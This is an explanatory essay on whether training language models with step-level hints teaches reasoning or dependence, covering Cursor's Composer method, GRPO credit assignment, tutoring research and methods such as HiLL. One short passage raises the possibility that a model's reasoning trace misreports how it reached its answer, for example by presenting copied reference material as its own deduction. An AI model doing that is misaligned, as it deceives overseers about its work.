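# Does targeted correction during training teach language models to reason, or to depend on hints?

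## What targeted correction is and how dependence on hints would show

Targeted correction is a way of training a language model by giving it help at the particular step where its attempt went wrong. The help is usually a hint, a piece of text that can range from a one-line pointer to a full solution. The model gets no help at test time, so the method works only if the model can then do alone what it first did with help.

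Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, describes a commercial use of targeted correction in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its May 2026 post releasing a new coding model. Composer works by calling tools, small programs that read a file or run a test. In Cursor's example, the model tries to call an unavailable tool during a long task, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. This is one bad call among hundreds, so it barely affects the final score. To correct it, the training system inserts a reminder at that turn, listing the available tools. The reminder makes the model less likely to call the missing tool and more likely to call a valid one. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the reminder toward its probabilities with the reminder.

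Cursor published no comparison that isolates the effect of this method. It called Composer 2.5 a substantial improvement on Composer 2, but it had also given the new model 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and either change could account for the gain. In a later talk, *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson called the feedback method very valuable but gave no figures. Cursor found the method worth using in a large training run, but it is not known what the model learned from it. The model may have learned to check which tools it has, which would help anywhere, or only to avoid one wrong tool name.

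### Some basics of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine these probabilities, and training means changing the weights.

An attempt is one complete run at a problem; papers also call it a rollout or a trajectory. In mathematics, an attempt usually consists of a reasoning trace (the text in which the model works toward its answer) followed by the answer. A coding agent's attempt also contains its tool calls and their results.

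In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect texts worth imitating and raise the probability of each token in them. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. In the version relevant here, a program checks each finished attempt and gives it 1 if the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. This method doesn't require written examples for the model to copy, but it does require a reliable check, which is why much of this research uses mathematics and code.

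Cursor's method needs one more idea, a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same options,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

In an invented example, a model without a reminder assigns 60% probability to the missing tool, 30% to the right tool and 10% to everything else. With the reminder, the probabilities are 5%, 85% and 10%. If P is the set without the reminder and Q is the set with it, the divergence is about 1.18 in natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two sets were identical, so training that reduces it pulls the model's predictions without the reminder toward those with it. The divergence is only loosely a "distance", because swapping P and Q changes it to about 0.76.

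### Why one score at the end is not enough

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method common in this literature, runs the model several times on the same problem and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. The difference is the attempt's advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. (GRPO also rescales these numbers by dividing them by the spread of the scores.) Every token in an attempt then gets that attempt's advantage, whatever the token contributed.

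As Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *InT*, this means that if an attempt fails because of its 120th step, training also discourages the 119 sound steps before it. If an attempt contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit-assignment problem.

When attempts are short and numerous, the errors in credit partly cancel, because a sound step appears in successes as well as failures and is reinforced on balance. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts. But attempts have grown longer. Zhang puts easy school mathematics at about 500 tokens, hard competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 or more, and agents that use tools at 100,000 to 500,000, over ten to more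 than a hundred turns. If such an agent fails, one wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

A trainer also can't assume that failed attempts go wrong early. Yang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro find the first mistake in failed mathematical attempts, and more than 60% came after the 50th step. The exact share depends on how well Gemini judges proofs, but the first mistakes were spread widely across the steps.

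When a problem is so hard that every attempt in a group fails, the average and all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from it. On a set of olympiad-level problems that Yang and colleagues compiled, more than 80% of groups had no success at the start of training. Even when a failed attempt does produce an update, a negative advantage only makes that attempt less likely and does not show what the model should have written.

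One remedy is to estimate the value of each step by running many continuations from it, but this takes a great deal of compute over hundreds of steps. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in papers up to July 2026, and *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026) still treats converting final outcomes into credit for single actions as a central challenge. Unlike a final score, targeted correction shows where the error is and supplies something better to put there. A person or model has to provide both. In mathematics, the information needed to do this usually comes from a reference solution, which is privileged information because the trainer has access to it but the model at test time does not.

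### Three ways for a hint to enter training

In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the hint in the prompt and reward the attempts the model makes while it can see the hint. Cursor instead shows the hint to a copy of the model, the hinted teacher, and trains the model to match the copy's predictions without seeing the hint. Yang and colleagues replace the wrong step in the reasoning trace with a correction, then use supervised fine-tuning to make the model more likely to produce the correction unprompted.

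### Practice scores and learning

Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as what an observer can measure during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new settings. Training can improve one while harming the other. In a 1968 experiment they review, people practised following a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movement. The guided group did better during training and on the first tests afterward. Six weeks later it did worse than the unguided group, and no better than people who had only watched.

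Part of that result has no counterpart in a language model, whose weights don't change between the end of training and the test, so a six-week delay has no effect on it. The removal of guidance does have a counterpart, since a model trained with hints can be tested without them. A model's predictions depend on everything in its prompt, so training it on problems with hints directly trains only its performance with hints. Whether the improvement extends to problems without hints has to be measured.

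Xia and colleagues give an example of how targeted correction could fail to teach reasoning. Suppose a model is stuck simplifying an expression. The hint "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy that the model might have found itself, and the model still has to do the factoring. A hint that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) gives it the critical step. Both hints may lead to a correct answer and the same reward, but with the second, the model is rewarded for reading a factorisation off the prompt, which it won't be able to do at test time.

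A model's score with hints is weak evidence of what it has learned. Suppose that before training, a model solves 30% of a set of problems alone and 80% with hints. The higher score can't reflect learning, because the model's weights haven't changed. Now suppose that four separate training runs start from this model, three with hints and one without, and that all four resulting models score 80% with hints.

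| Invented example | With hints | Same problems, no hints | New problems, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Run A, trained with hints | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Run B, trained with hints | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Run C, trained with hints | 80% | 74% | 55% |
| Run D, same amount of training, no hints | 80% | 60% | 52% |

The first column is the same for every run. Run A shows dependence, because the model does well with the hint but keeps none of the improvement without it. In run B, the model remembers its training problems but can do little else. In run C, the model did learn, since it went from 30% to 55% on problems it had never seen. But run D reached 52% without hints, so the hints account for only about three of the 25 points gained in run C.

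### What a claim of learning has to pass

The table already contains most of the tests. The minimum is to test the model without help on its training problems, which is enough to identify a model like run A's. The next is a test on new problems, because a model can memorise answers it first reached with help.

Problems used to test a model on new material must not have appeared in its training data, which is hard to guarantee. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which announced a later model released with SpaceXAI, disclosed that training had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor's in-house benchmark draws on that code, which gave the model an advantage. Cursor could not determine how large the advantage was, so it left the score out.

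A harder test uses new *kinds* of problem. For the missing-tool example, the test could put the model in a coding environment with a different set of tools. A model that had learned to check the list of available tools would still use tools that exist, while one that had learned to avoid a particular name would probably go back to inventing them. Testing in the original environment would not have revealed this difference. Soderstrom and Bjork similarly want human instruction to produce flexible skills, meaning skills that people can use in contexts different from those in which they practised.

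Training with hints also has to be compared with an equal amount of training without them, and methods that use hints tend to use more of every training resource. In Xia and colleagues' system, whenever all attempts at a problem fail, a second model writes several hints and the first model makes a new group of attempts with each valid one. A comparison model that gets the same number of updates but none of those extra attempts has had less practice. A second useful comparison uses an irrelevant hint. If a reminder about the wrong topic, inserted at the same turn, produces the same gain, then the benefit came from the interruption or the additional training at that point, not from the hint's content.

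All of these tests evaluate answers. A model could pass every one and still write a reasoning trace that misreports how it reached its answer, for instance by presenting as a deduction something it had picked up from a reference solution. Detecting this requires separate tests.

### The assistance dilemma

Giving less help might avoid producing a model like run A's, but with too little help a model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, which leaves reinforcement learning with no successes to reinforce. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors for schoolchildren, named the human version of this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. The dilemma is how much information instruction should give a learner and how much it should withhold so that the learner has to produce it.

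LearnLab's *Assistance*, a reference page on the science of instruction, measures assistance by the probability that the learner performs well during training. A worked example therefore counts as more assistance than the problem alone, because it also includes the steps and answer. By this definition, a high success rate during training indicates a large amount of assistance, and it cannot also be evidence of learning. LearnLab notes that less assistance is sometimes better, perhaps because it requires more thought.

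Withholding help can be a bigger problem for a language model than for a student. A student may still learn something from failing to solve a problem, but a GRPO group in which every attempt fails produces an update of exactly zero. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds a hint only when every attempt in a small trial group has earned the same score. How much to put in the hint is a separate choice, and the right amount may change during training. LearnLab's "assistance hypothesis" is that more competent learners may benefit from less help. If this is also true of models, a hint that suits the start of a training run could give too much help by the end.

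## What tutoring research found about help and later unaided performance

Programmers have been building software that corrects students one step at a time since the late 1960s. Students usually do better while the software is helping them, so its designers have had to find out whether any of the improvement lasts without the help, as trainers of language models now do. Decades of experiments show that help with individual steps can raise later unaided scores considerably, but also that students can complete a lesson by relying on hints and learn little from it.

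### How a step-based tutor works

Kurt VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes tutoring software as two nested loops. The outer loop chooses a problem, and the inner loop runs once for each step the student enters, such as a line of algebra or an arrow on a force diagram. The software compares the step with the steps it expects and marks it right or wrong. Andes, a physics tutor that VanLehn helped build, colours correct steps green and wrong ones red.

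When a student asks for help, Andes shows a series of hints, each giving away more than the last. In one problem, an elevator is moving down and slowing. The first hint only tells the student to notice that the elevator is slowing. The next gives the general rule that a slowing object accelerates in the direction opposite to its velocity, and another applies that rule to the elevator. The last, which researchers call the bottom-out hint, gives the answer, an acceleration arrow pointing straight up, so the student only has to draw it.

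Some tutors also recognise particular mistakes. A student who turns 2 + 3x = 20 into 5x = 20 has probably added the 2 and the 3 before multiplying. A tutor that detects this error can ask about the addition first and only later show how to isolate x. To build this ability, developers must observe students making the error, work out its cause and write code that detects it.

All of this requires a solution worked out beforehand. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, explains that software can check whether an essay on why the sky is blue covers how air affects shorter wavelengths of light. With an essay on why the blues are popular, it can help only with the mechanics of writing, because nobody can list the steps of the argument in advance. Targeted correction of language models has a similar limit, since it usually relies on a reference solution. Even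 in mathematics or programming, a student may enter a step that the software's developers did not list. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a program for high schools, treats such a step as wrong, while SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database language, treats it as right because students sometimes find correct solutions that its developers did not anticipate.

Tutoring software can't observe what a student has learned, so VanLehn distinguishes a step, which happens on the screen, from a learning event, in which the student forms or applies a piece of knowledge. For example, a student who copies the last hint about the elevator draws the same arrow as one who worked out the arrow's direction.

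### How much step-by-step help improves test scores

*The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2011) reviewed experiments that compared tutoring with instruction in the same content without a tutor. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations and step-based software by 0.76. An advantage of 0.76 would put the average tutored student ahead of about 78% of the untutored ones.

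The review also covered answer-based tutoring software, which responds only to the student's final answer, and substep-based software, which discusses the reasoning behind individual steps. In his 2012 presentation, VanLehn tabulated the results, including those from experiments that directly compared two kinds of tutoring.

| Comparison | Number of results | Average advantage, in standard deviations | Share statistically reliable |
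|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software over no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based software over no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based software over no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human tutors over no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based over answer-based software | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based over step-based software | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human tutors over step-based software | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |

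VanLehn found that tutoring became more effective as the tutor responded to smaller pieces of the work, but that the benefit levelled off at individual steps. Many researchers had expected it to keep growing. None of the 11 direct comparisons showed a reliable advantage for also discussing the reasoning behind steps.

The comparison between step-based and answer-based software is the most relevant to language models, because it resembles the difference between correcting a step and scoring a finished attempt. It is also one of the weakest in the table. The 0.76 and 0.31 come from different experiments, with different students and subjects, and only two results compare the two kinds of software directly. On average, the step-based kind did better by 0.40 in these two results, but only one is statistically reliable.

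Other reviews also found that step-based tutors work, though results varied. *Cognitive tutors* (Anderson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed ten years of the group's own software for programming, geometry and algebra. Early evaluations usually, but not always, showed significant gains. In the best cases, students needed only a third of the time to become at least as proficient as those in ordinary instruction. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations across 50 evaluations. The size of the gain depended heavily on whether the test was locally written or standardised.

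### Why Bloom's "two sigma" did not hold up

Before VanLehn's review, many people believed human tutors were much more effective than this. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), Paul von Hippel traced the claim to its sources and found that essentially all the evidence came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke.

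Von Hippel found that the dissertations by Anania and Burke reported small but well-designed experiments. Anania and Burke randomly assigned 4th, 5th and 8th graders to ordinary classes, classes with extra quizzes and feedback, or individual tutors. After three weeks, the tutored students outscored those in ordinary classes by about two standard deviations.

However, the tutored students also received extra quizzes and feedback. Whenever one scored below 80% on a unit quiz (90% in Burke's study), the tutor went over the missed material and gave another quiz, which added about an hour of instruction a week. The students who had the extra quizzes and feedback but no tutor scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the ordinary classes, so tutoring itself can account for only about 0.9.

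The choice of test also made a large effect more likely. Anania and Burke chose probability and mapmaking because the students knew nothing about them, then tested only what the three weeks had covered. In a 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik found an average effect of 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests written by each study's researchers, but only 0.27 on broader standardised tests. A 2020 review of 96 studies found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, and none of the studies reached two.

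VanLehn's effect size of 0.79 for human tutors is close to the average for narrow tests, so it may be a good estimate of how well tutored students learn a particular lesson but too high for how much they improve at the subject.

### Feedback that works only while it lasts

Some of the earliest evidence that learners can come to depend on feedback comes from research on movement. In 1984 Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter reviewed studies of "knowledge of results", which means telling learners after each try how far they were from the target. Most had compared groups while they were still getting feedback, and the groups given frequent feedback did best. When researchers tested people without feedback, that advantage often disappeared or reversed.

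Salmoni and colleagues proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. Feedback improves performance during practice by steering the next try toward the target. But a learner who can count on feedback may pay less attention to how the movement feels, which is all they can use to correct themselves once the feedback stops.

In 1990, Winstein and Schmidt had people learn to move a lever in a set pattern. One group got feedback after every try. The other got it after half of their tries on average, frequently at first and then less and less often. The groups did about equally well in practice, but a day later, without feedback, the group that had received less of it was more accurate. The experiment changed both the amount of feedback and its schedule, so it can't show which mattered.

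Winstein and Schmidt's learners, unlike the guided group in the 1968 joystick experiment, made every movement themselves, and their only help was accurate information about their errors. Even this help made their practice scores a poor measure of what they had learned.

### Students who click through to the last hint

Step-based tutors offer a more obvious shortcut, since students can skip to the hint that gives the step away. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger reported in 2000 that students often clicked rapidly through the early hints to reach it, while others kept guessing and refused to ask for help they needed. In later work on a geometry tutor, Aleven and colleagues classed 72% of students' actions as unproductive help-seeking, which included avoiding help as well as abusing it.

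Ryan Baker and colleagues (2004) watched students in classrooms and recorded when they "gamed the system" by guessing repeatedly or rushing to the last hint. On average, students spent only about 3% of their time doing this. But students who frequently gamed the system learned about two thirds as much as others who had started with similar knowledge. Gaming may not have caused all of that difference, since students who were already bored or lost might game the system more and learn less.

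Ido Roll and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each student with himself or herself. As EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) explains, they judged whether a student had used or avoided help sensibly on one step of a geometry problem, then tracked the student's later learning. When students overused help, they tended to do worse on later steps that needed the same skill. On steps where they had little of the required skill, they learned more after trying and failing than after asking for help. The comparison rules out fixed differences between students, such as general ability, as an explanation, but not changes in a student's mood or concentration from one step to the next.

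Human tutors can cause the same problem even when students don't take shortcuts. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* cites studies in which inexperienced tutors prompted students too much, which reduced both their errors and their learning. More experienced tutors tended to let students do as much of the work as possible. A low error rate during tutoring can therefore be a sign of too much help, as can a high success rate when a model trains with hints.

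### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

In these studies, students who got too much help usually learned less than they could have. In a field experiment in high school mathematics, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues found that help could leave students worse off than no help at all (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They studied nearly a thousand students in Turkey across three grades. Some practised with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and others without one, and then everyone took an exam without it.

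The experiment used two chatbots. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give students the answer. GPT Tutor had instructions to give students hints but not the answer. The table gives each group's scores relative to those of students who had practised without AI.

| Chatbot used in practice | Practice score | Exam score, no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

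Bastani and colleagues concluded that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice and did worse on their own as a result. A teacher who looked only at practice scores would have ranked practicing with the plain chatbot well above practicing without one. Even run A, in the previous section's invented example, did no worse without hints after training than before.

GPT Tutor is the main evidence against the claim that AI help is bad for learning, because it largely removed the harm. During practice, its students scored more than twice as high as students without AI, but they did no better on the exam, which they took without the chatbot. They were dependent on the chatbot in the sense that they lost their whole advantage without it, even though using it did them no damage.

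It is also hard to say which feature of GPT Tutor removed the harm. Its instructions contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes, while GPT Base had to solve the problems itself and often got them wrong. Students with GPT Tutor therefore got more accurate help as well as fewer direct answers. An experiment that gave both chatbots the solutions and let only one reveal the answers would separate these effects.

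More recent studies in other settings have found similar harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50% and the others 67%. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations, or otherwise kept thinking about the code, tended to do better than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so their way of using it may not have caused the difference.

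The education think tank FutureEd described *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on students' word problems, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of empirical studies, likewise found that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guardrails. Microsoft sells AI products to schools, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate this finding. Both sources support the direction of Bastani and colleagues' result, but the 17% estimate comes from one experiment on one subject with one chatbot, and much better chatbots are now available.

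### When the last hint teaches

Students can learn a great deal from worked examples, which show a full solution, so giving away a step does not always prevent learning. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, proposed that some students who click through to the last hint are looking for a worked example. On this view, whether they learn from it depends on whether they think about it.

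Shih and colleagues tested the idea with records from 39 students who had used a geometry tutor. The records showed when each student clicked or typed, but not what the student was thinking. To estimate the time spent thinking about a last hint, they added two quantities:

thinking time = (time from hint to answer − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on such a step).

The first bracket estimates how long the student thinks before entering the answer, and the second estimates how long they think afterward, which the records show as a delay on the next step. For example, if a student takes 9 seconds to enter an answer that takes 1 second to type, then spends 7 seconds on a next step that usually takes 5, the estimate is 8 + 2 = 10 seconds. Shih and colleagues used medians for each student so that a few long interruptions, such as a chat with a neighbour, would not distort the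 result.

Among 18 students who used the ordinary tutor, those who spent longer thinking tended to gain more between the tests before and after the lessons. The correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Total time with the tutor had a correlation of only 0.23 with gains. In another group of 19, the software also prompted students to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem, which gave a more direct measure of thinking after the answer. The correlation in that group was 0.41.

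These are small groups, and nobody assigned students to think for longer. Careful students may pause over hints but learn more for other reasons. Thinking time barely correlated with scores on the first test, so it was not simply a sign that students already knew more geometry. Students did not on average think longer about the last hints when the software asked for justifications, so asking for an explanation may not be enough to produce the reflection that seems to help.

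A randomised experiment by Inventado and colleagues (2016) gives some further support to the last hint, the one that contains the answer. For the first three problems of a mathematics assignment, one group could ask for a series of progressively stronger hints and another could see only the last one. The group with the full series did no better and took significantly longer. Three problems are too few to settle the question, but the result is evidence against the idea that a hint is harmful just because it contains the answer.

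### What applies to language models and what does not

In language models, as in students, doing well in practice is different from learning, and the same tests can tell the two apart. Bloom's two-sigma result shows how tutoring can look more effective than it is when the tutored group gets extra practice and the test covers only what the lesson did.

Language models can also learn to copy from hints, but for a different reason than students. A student who clicks through to the last hint saves effort, whereas a model has no comparable wish to avoid work. In reinforcement learning, however, if attempts that copy a step from the hint succeed more often, training makes copying more likely. VanLehn describes tutors that take off points for each hint and others that make students wait before they see the last one. Taking off points could affect a model because it would change the reward, but making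 it wait would have no effect.

A version of the guidance hypothesis may also hold for language models. People who could count on feedback seem to have neglected the feel of their own movement. Similarly, if a hint predicts the next step better than the problem does, training a model with the hint in its prompt may do little to strengthen its use of the problem. The lever experiment is only an analogy here, so researchers would have to test this on models.

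Explanations based on human limits and feelings are less useful for understanding language models. Psychologists often explain the value of worked examples by working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A beginner who is struggling with a problem has little capacity left to learn from it. Models can also process only a limited amount of text, but the calculation that updates their weights is separate and doesn't use up capacity needed for the problem.

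Motivation also differs between students and models. In VanLehn's view, engagement is arguably the most important factor in students' classroom success, and tutors work partly by keeping students engaged. A model in training doesn't get bored and drift off task. Some of the 0.76 standard deviations that students gain from step-based tutors may come from better engagement, so the figure does not predict how much a model would gain from correction at each step.

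Roll and colleagues found that trying and failing can be followed by more learning than asking for help. This finding doesn't carry over to GRPO, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update.

VanLehn wrote *What Do Human Tutors Do?* partly for people who want to teach robots and software agents by talking to them. He found that human tutors are good at noticing errors but rarely work out the misconception behind them, and that telling tutors about a student's misconceptions usually doesn't make their teaching more effective. Tutors mostly reteach the correct method, which is enough for most students. Targeted correction of a language model might likewise work without diagnosing why the model went wrong. But a student who hears the correct method can compare it with the mistaken one and repair the underlying idea, and a weight update may not have the same effect.

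Cursor's method shows the reminder only to a copy of the model, which a tutor can't do because a student who has read a hint can't unread it. None of the human experiments has an equivalent condition, because their learners always practised with the help they later lost. The closest match to those experiments is training a model by having it attempt a problem with the hint in its prompt and rewarding it if it succeeds.

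## Reinforcement learning on attempts made with a hint

Trainers put hints in a model's prompt during reinforcement learning mainly to get successful attempts at problems the model can't solve alone. In several experiments, models trained this way did better on unaided tests than models trained without hints. In others, the hints raised the model's reward during training but barely improved its unaided scores, or lowered them.

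### How often GRPO has something to learn from

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt and makes G attempts. The chance that all of them succeed is p^G, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. GRPO can learn only from a mixed group, one with at least one success and one failure, and the chance of that is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With p = 0.01 and G = 8, this is about 7.7%, so about 92% of groups produce no update. With p = 0.5 it is 99.2%. With p = 0.99 it is 7.7% again, because nearly every group is all successes. A hint that raised the model's success rate from 1% to 99% would therefore produce no more mixed groups, and the ideal hint would raise the rate to about 50%.

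Problems that a model almost never solves are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, 32 attempts at each problem in a mathematics training set. The model solved fewer than half of the problems even once. They then tried to train it on its hardest problems without hints. Rewarding less predictable output made the model's writing increasingly random but did not make more problems solvable. They also mixed in easier problems, hoping the model would learn skills it could use on the hard ones, but it solved fewer hard problems than when it trained on those alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already earn rewards and slows its progress on the rest.

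### Giving a hint only when every attempt fails

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, give the model no hints for the first 15% of training, because it soon solves some problems that it fails at first, for instance once it has learned the answer format. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, their system tries hints of increasing strength. The weakest names a concept or formula, a stronger one outlines a plan, and the strongest gives a step of the calculation. The system stops at the first hint that leads to a correct solution and replaces one of the failed attempts in the group with that solution. GRPO can then update the model, although it compares a successful attempt that had a hint with failures that did not.

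With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.2% with ordinary GRPO. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, where the score rose by four problems, from 30.0% to 43.3%.

When the system updates the model on the successful attempt, the hint stays in the prompt. It might seem better to take the hint out and train the model to produce the same attempt alone, since that is what it will have to do at test time. But an attempt that depends on a hint can be extremely improbable without it, and Zhang and colleagues found that training on the mismatch made learning unstable. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, whose method goes by the name SAGE, keeps the hint in the prompt for the same reason. (Self-distillation does train the model without the hint, but with a different kind of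 update.)

When the hint stays in the prompt during training, the model gets better at solving problems without it only because it uses the same weights in both cases.

### Writing a hint for a particular failure

Xia and colleagues designed their system, HiLL, to favour hints whose benefit is likely to carry over. HiLL trains two models together, a reasoner that solves problems and a hinter that writes hints. The reasoner first makes eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, HiLL shows the hinter one of them, chosen at random, along with the problem and a reference solution. The hinter looks for what went wrong and writes four hints. HiLL rejects any hint found to reveal the answer or a key intermediate result, and the reasoner makes eight new attempts with each remaining hint.

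HiLL scores each hint by multiplying two numbers. One is the chance of a mixed group, calculated from the reasoner's success rate with that hint. The other is the transfer weight, which is lower if the successful attempts depended heavily on the hint. The eight attempts made with the best-scoring hint then replace the eight failures in the reasoner's GRPO update. The hinter also gets a GRPO update, based on the scores of its four hints, with a penalty for rejected hints.

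The wording around a hint can affect the reasoner's output. Xia and colleagues add the hint after the question without introducing it. When they introduced it with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you", the reasoner tended to write "Given the hint", which it would rarely write without a hint.

Training the hinter keeps the hints suited to the reasoner as it changes. *Teach to Learn* (2026), which trains a single model both to write hints and to solve problems, independently supports this. In its experiments, keeping the hints up to date helped more than having a larger model write them. The score was 48.1% with fixed hints from a model with 8 billion weights, 48.8% with fixed hints from one with 30 billion, and 50.2% with hints from the current version of the model in training.

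### Hint reliance and the transfer bound

To calculate the transfer weight, Xia and colleagues compare the probability of a successful attempt with and without the hint. For a question q, a hint h and an attempt τ, they define hint reliance as

ρ(τ) = log P(τ | q + h) − log P(τ | q),

using natural logarithms. A reliance of 0 means that the attempt is equally probable either way. A reliance of 1 means that it is about 2.7 times as probable with the hint, and a reliance of 5 means about 148 times. The software can calculate this by running the model over the finished attempt twice, once with the hint in the prompt and once without.

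Let ρ without the τ be the average reliance of the correct attempts that the model makes with a hint. Let p_h be the model's success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. Xia and colleagues prove that

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ).

The proof is short. The probability of a particular correct attempt is the probability of getting the problem right at all, times the share of that attempt among all correct ones. With the hint, this is p_h · A_h(τ), and without it, p · A(τ), where A_h and A stand for those shares. Substituting these into the definition gives

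ρ(τ) = log(p_h / p) + log(A_h(τ) / A(τ)).

Averaging over correct attempts made with the hint leaves the first term the same and turns the second into the KL divergence between A_h and A, which is never negative. So ρ ≥ log(p_h / p), and rearranging gives the bound.

If a model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ = 1, it must succeed at least 0.5 × 0.368 = 18% of the time without it. If ρ = 5, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5 × 0.0067 = 0.34%, or about one success in 300 attempts. So low reliance means the model can already produce such solutions without the hint, at least occasionally, and reinforcing these solutions would plausibly make them more frequent.

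### What the bound leaves open

However, both p and p_h describe the model before the update. The bound gives a minimum for how often that model solves the problem without the hint. It does not cover how much training on the hinted attempts will change that rate, which is what a trainer needs to know.

The guarantee is also strongest where the hint is least necessary. In the example with ρ = 1, the model solves the problem at least 18% of the time without help, so only about 20% of groups of eight attempts would fail completely, and ordinary GRPO could already learn from the problem. By contrast, a hint that makes a nearly unsolvable problem solvable must have high reliance, because ρ ≥ log(p_h / p). If a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, its reliance is at least log 500, or about 6.2, however well it is written.

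In practice, HiLL divides each attempt's reliance by the number of tokens in the attempt instead of using ρ itself, so that long attempts don't score badly just for being long. It then calculates the transfer weight as exp(−reliance per token / 0.3). In the example above, if every attempt is 1,000 tokens long, a total reliance of 6.2 becomes 0.0062 per token and the transfer weight is 0.98, which is almost no penalty. Using the total would have given a weight of about one billionth, and HiLL would have discarded the kind of hint needed for training.

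The per-token average makes the method workable, but the proof does not apply to this average. Putting an average of 0.0062 into the bound would imply that the model solves the problem at least 49.7% of the time without the hint, when the true figure is 0.1%. The average may still be useful for ranking hints, because among attempts of similar length, a lower average means less total reliance on the hint. Experiments are needed to determine whether using it trains models to reason better.

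### How much HiLL improved unaided scores

Xia and colleagues trained two small open models on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested them without hints. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on two that cover science and other subjects.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other subjects | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects |
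|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 22.5% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| HiLL without the transfer weight | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

HiLL beat GRPO in mathematics by 2.7 percentage points on the Llama model and 3.1 on the Qwen model, and it also did better in subjects outside its training. Neither model became dependent on hints as run A did in the invented example, where the whole improvement vanished when the hints were removed. The transfer weight added 0.9 points on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen, so most of HiLL's advantage on Llama and about half of it on Qwen remained without the weight.

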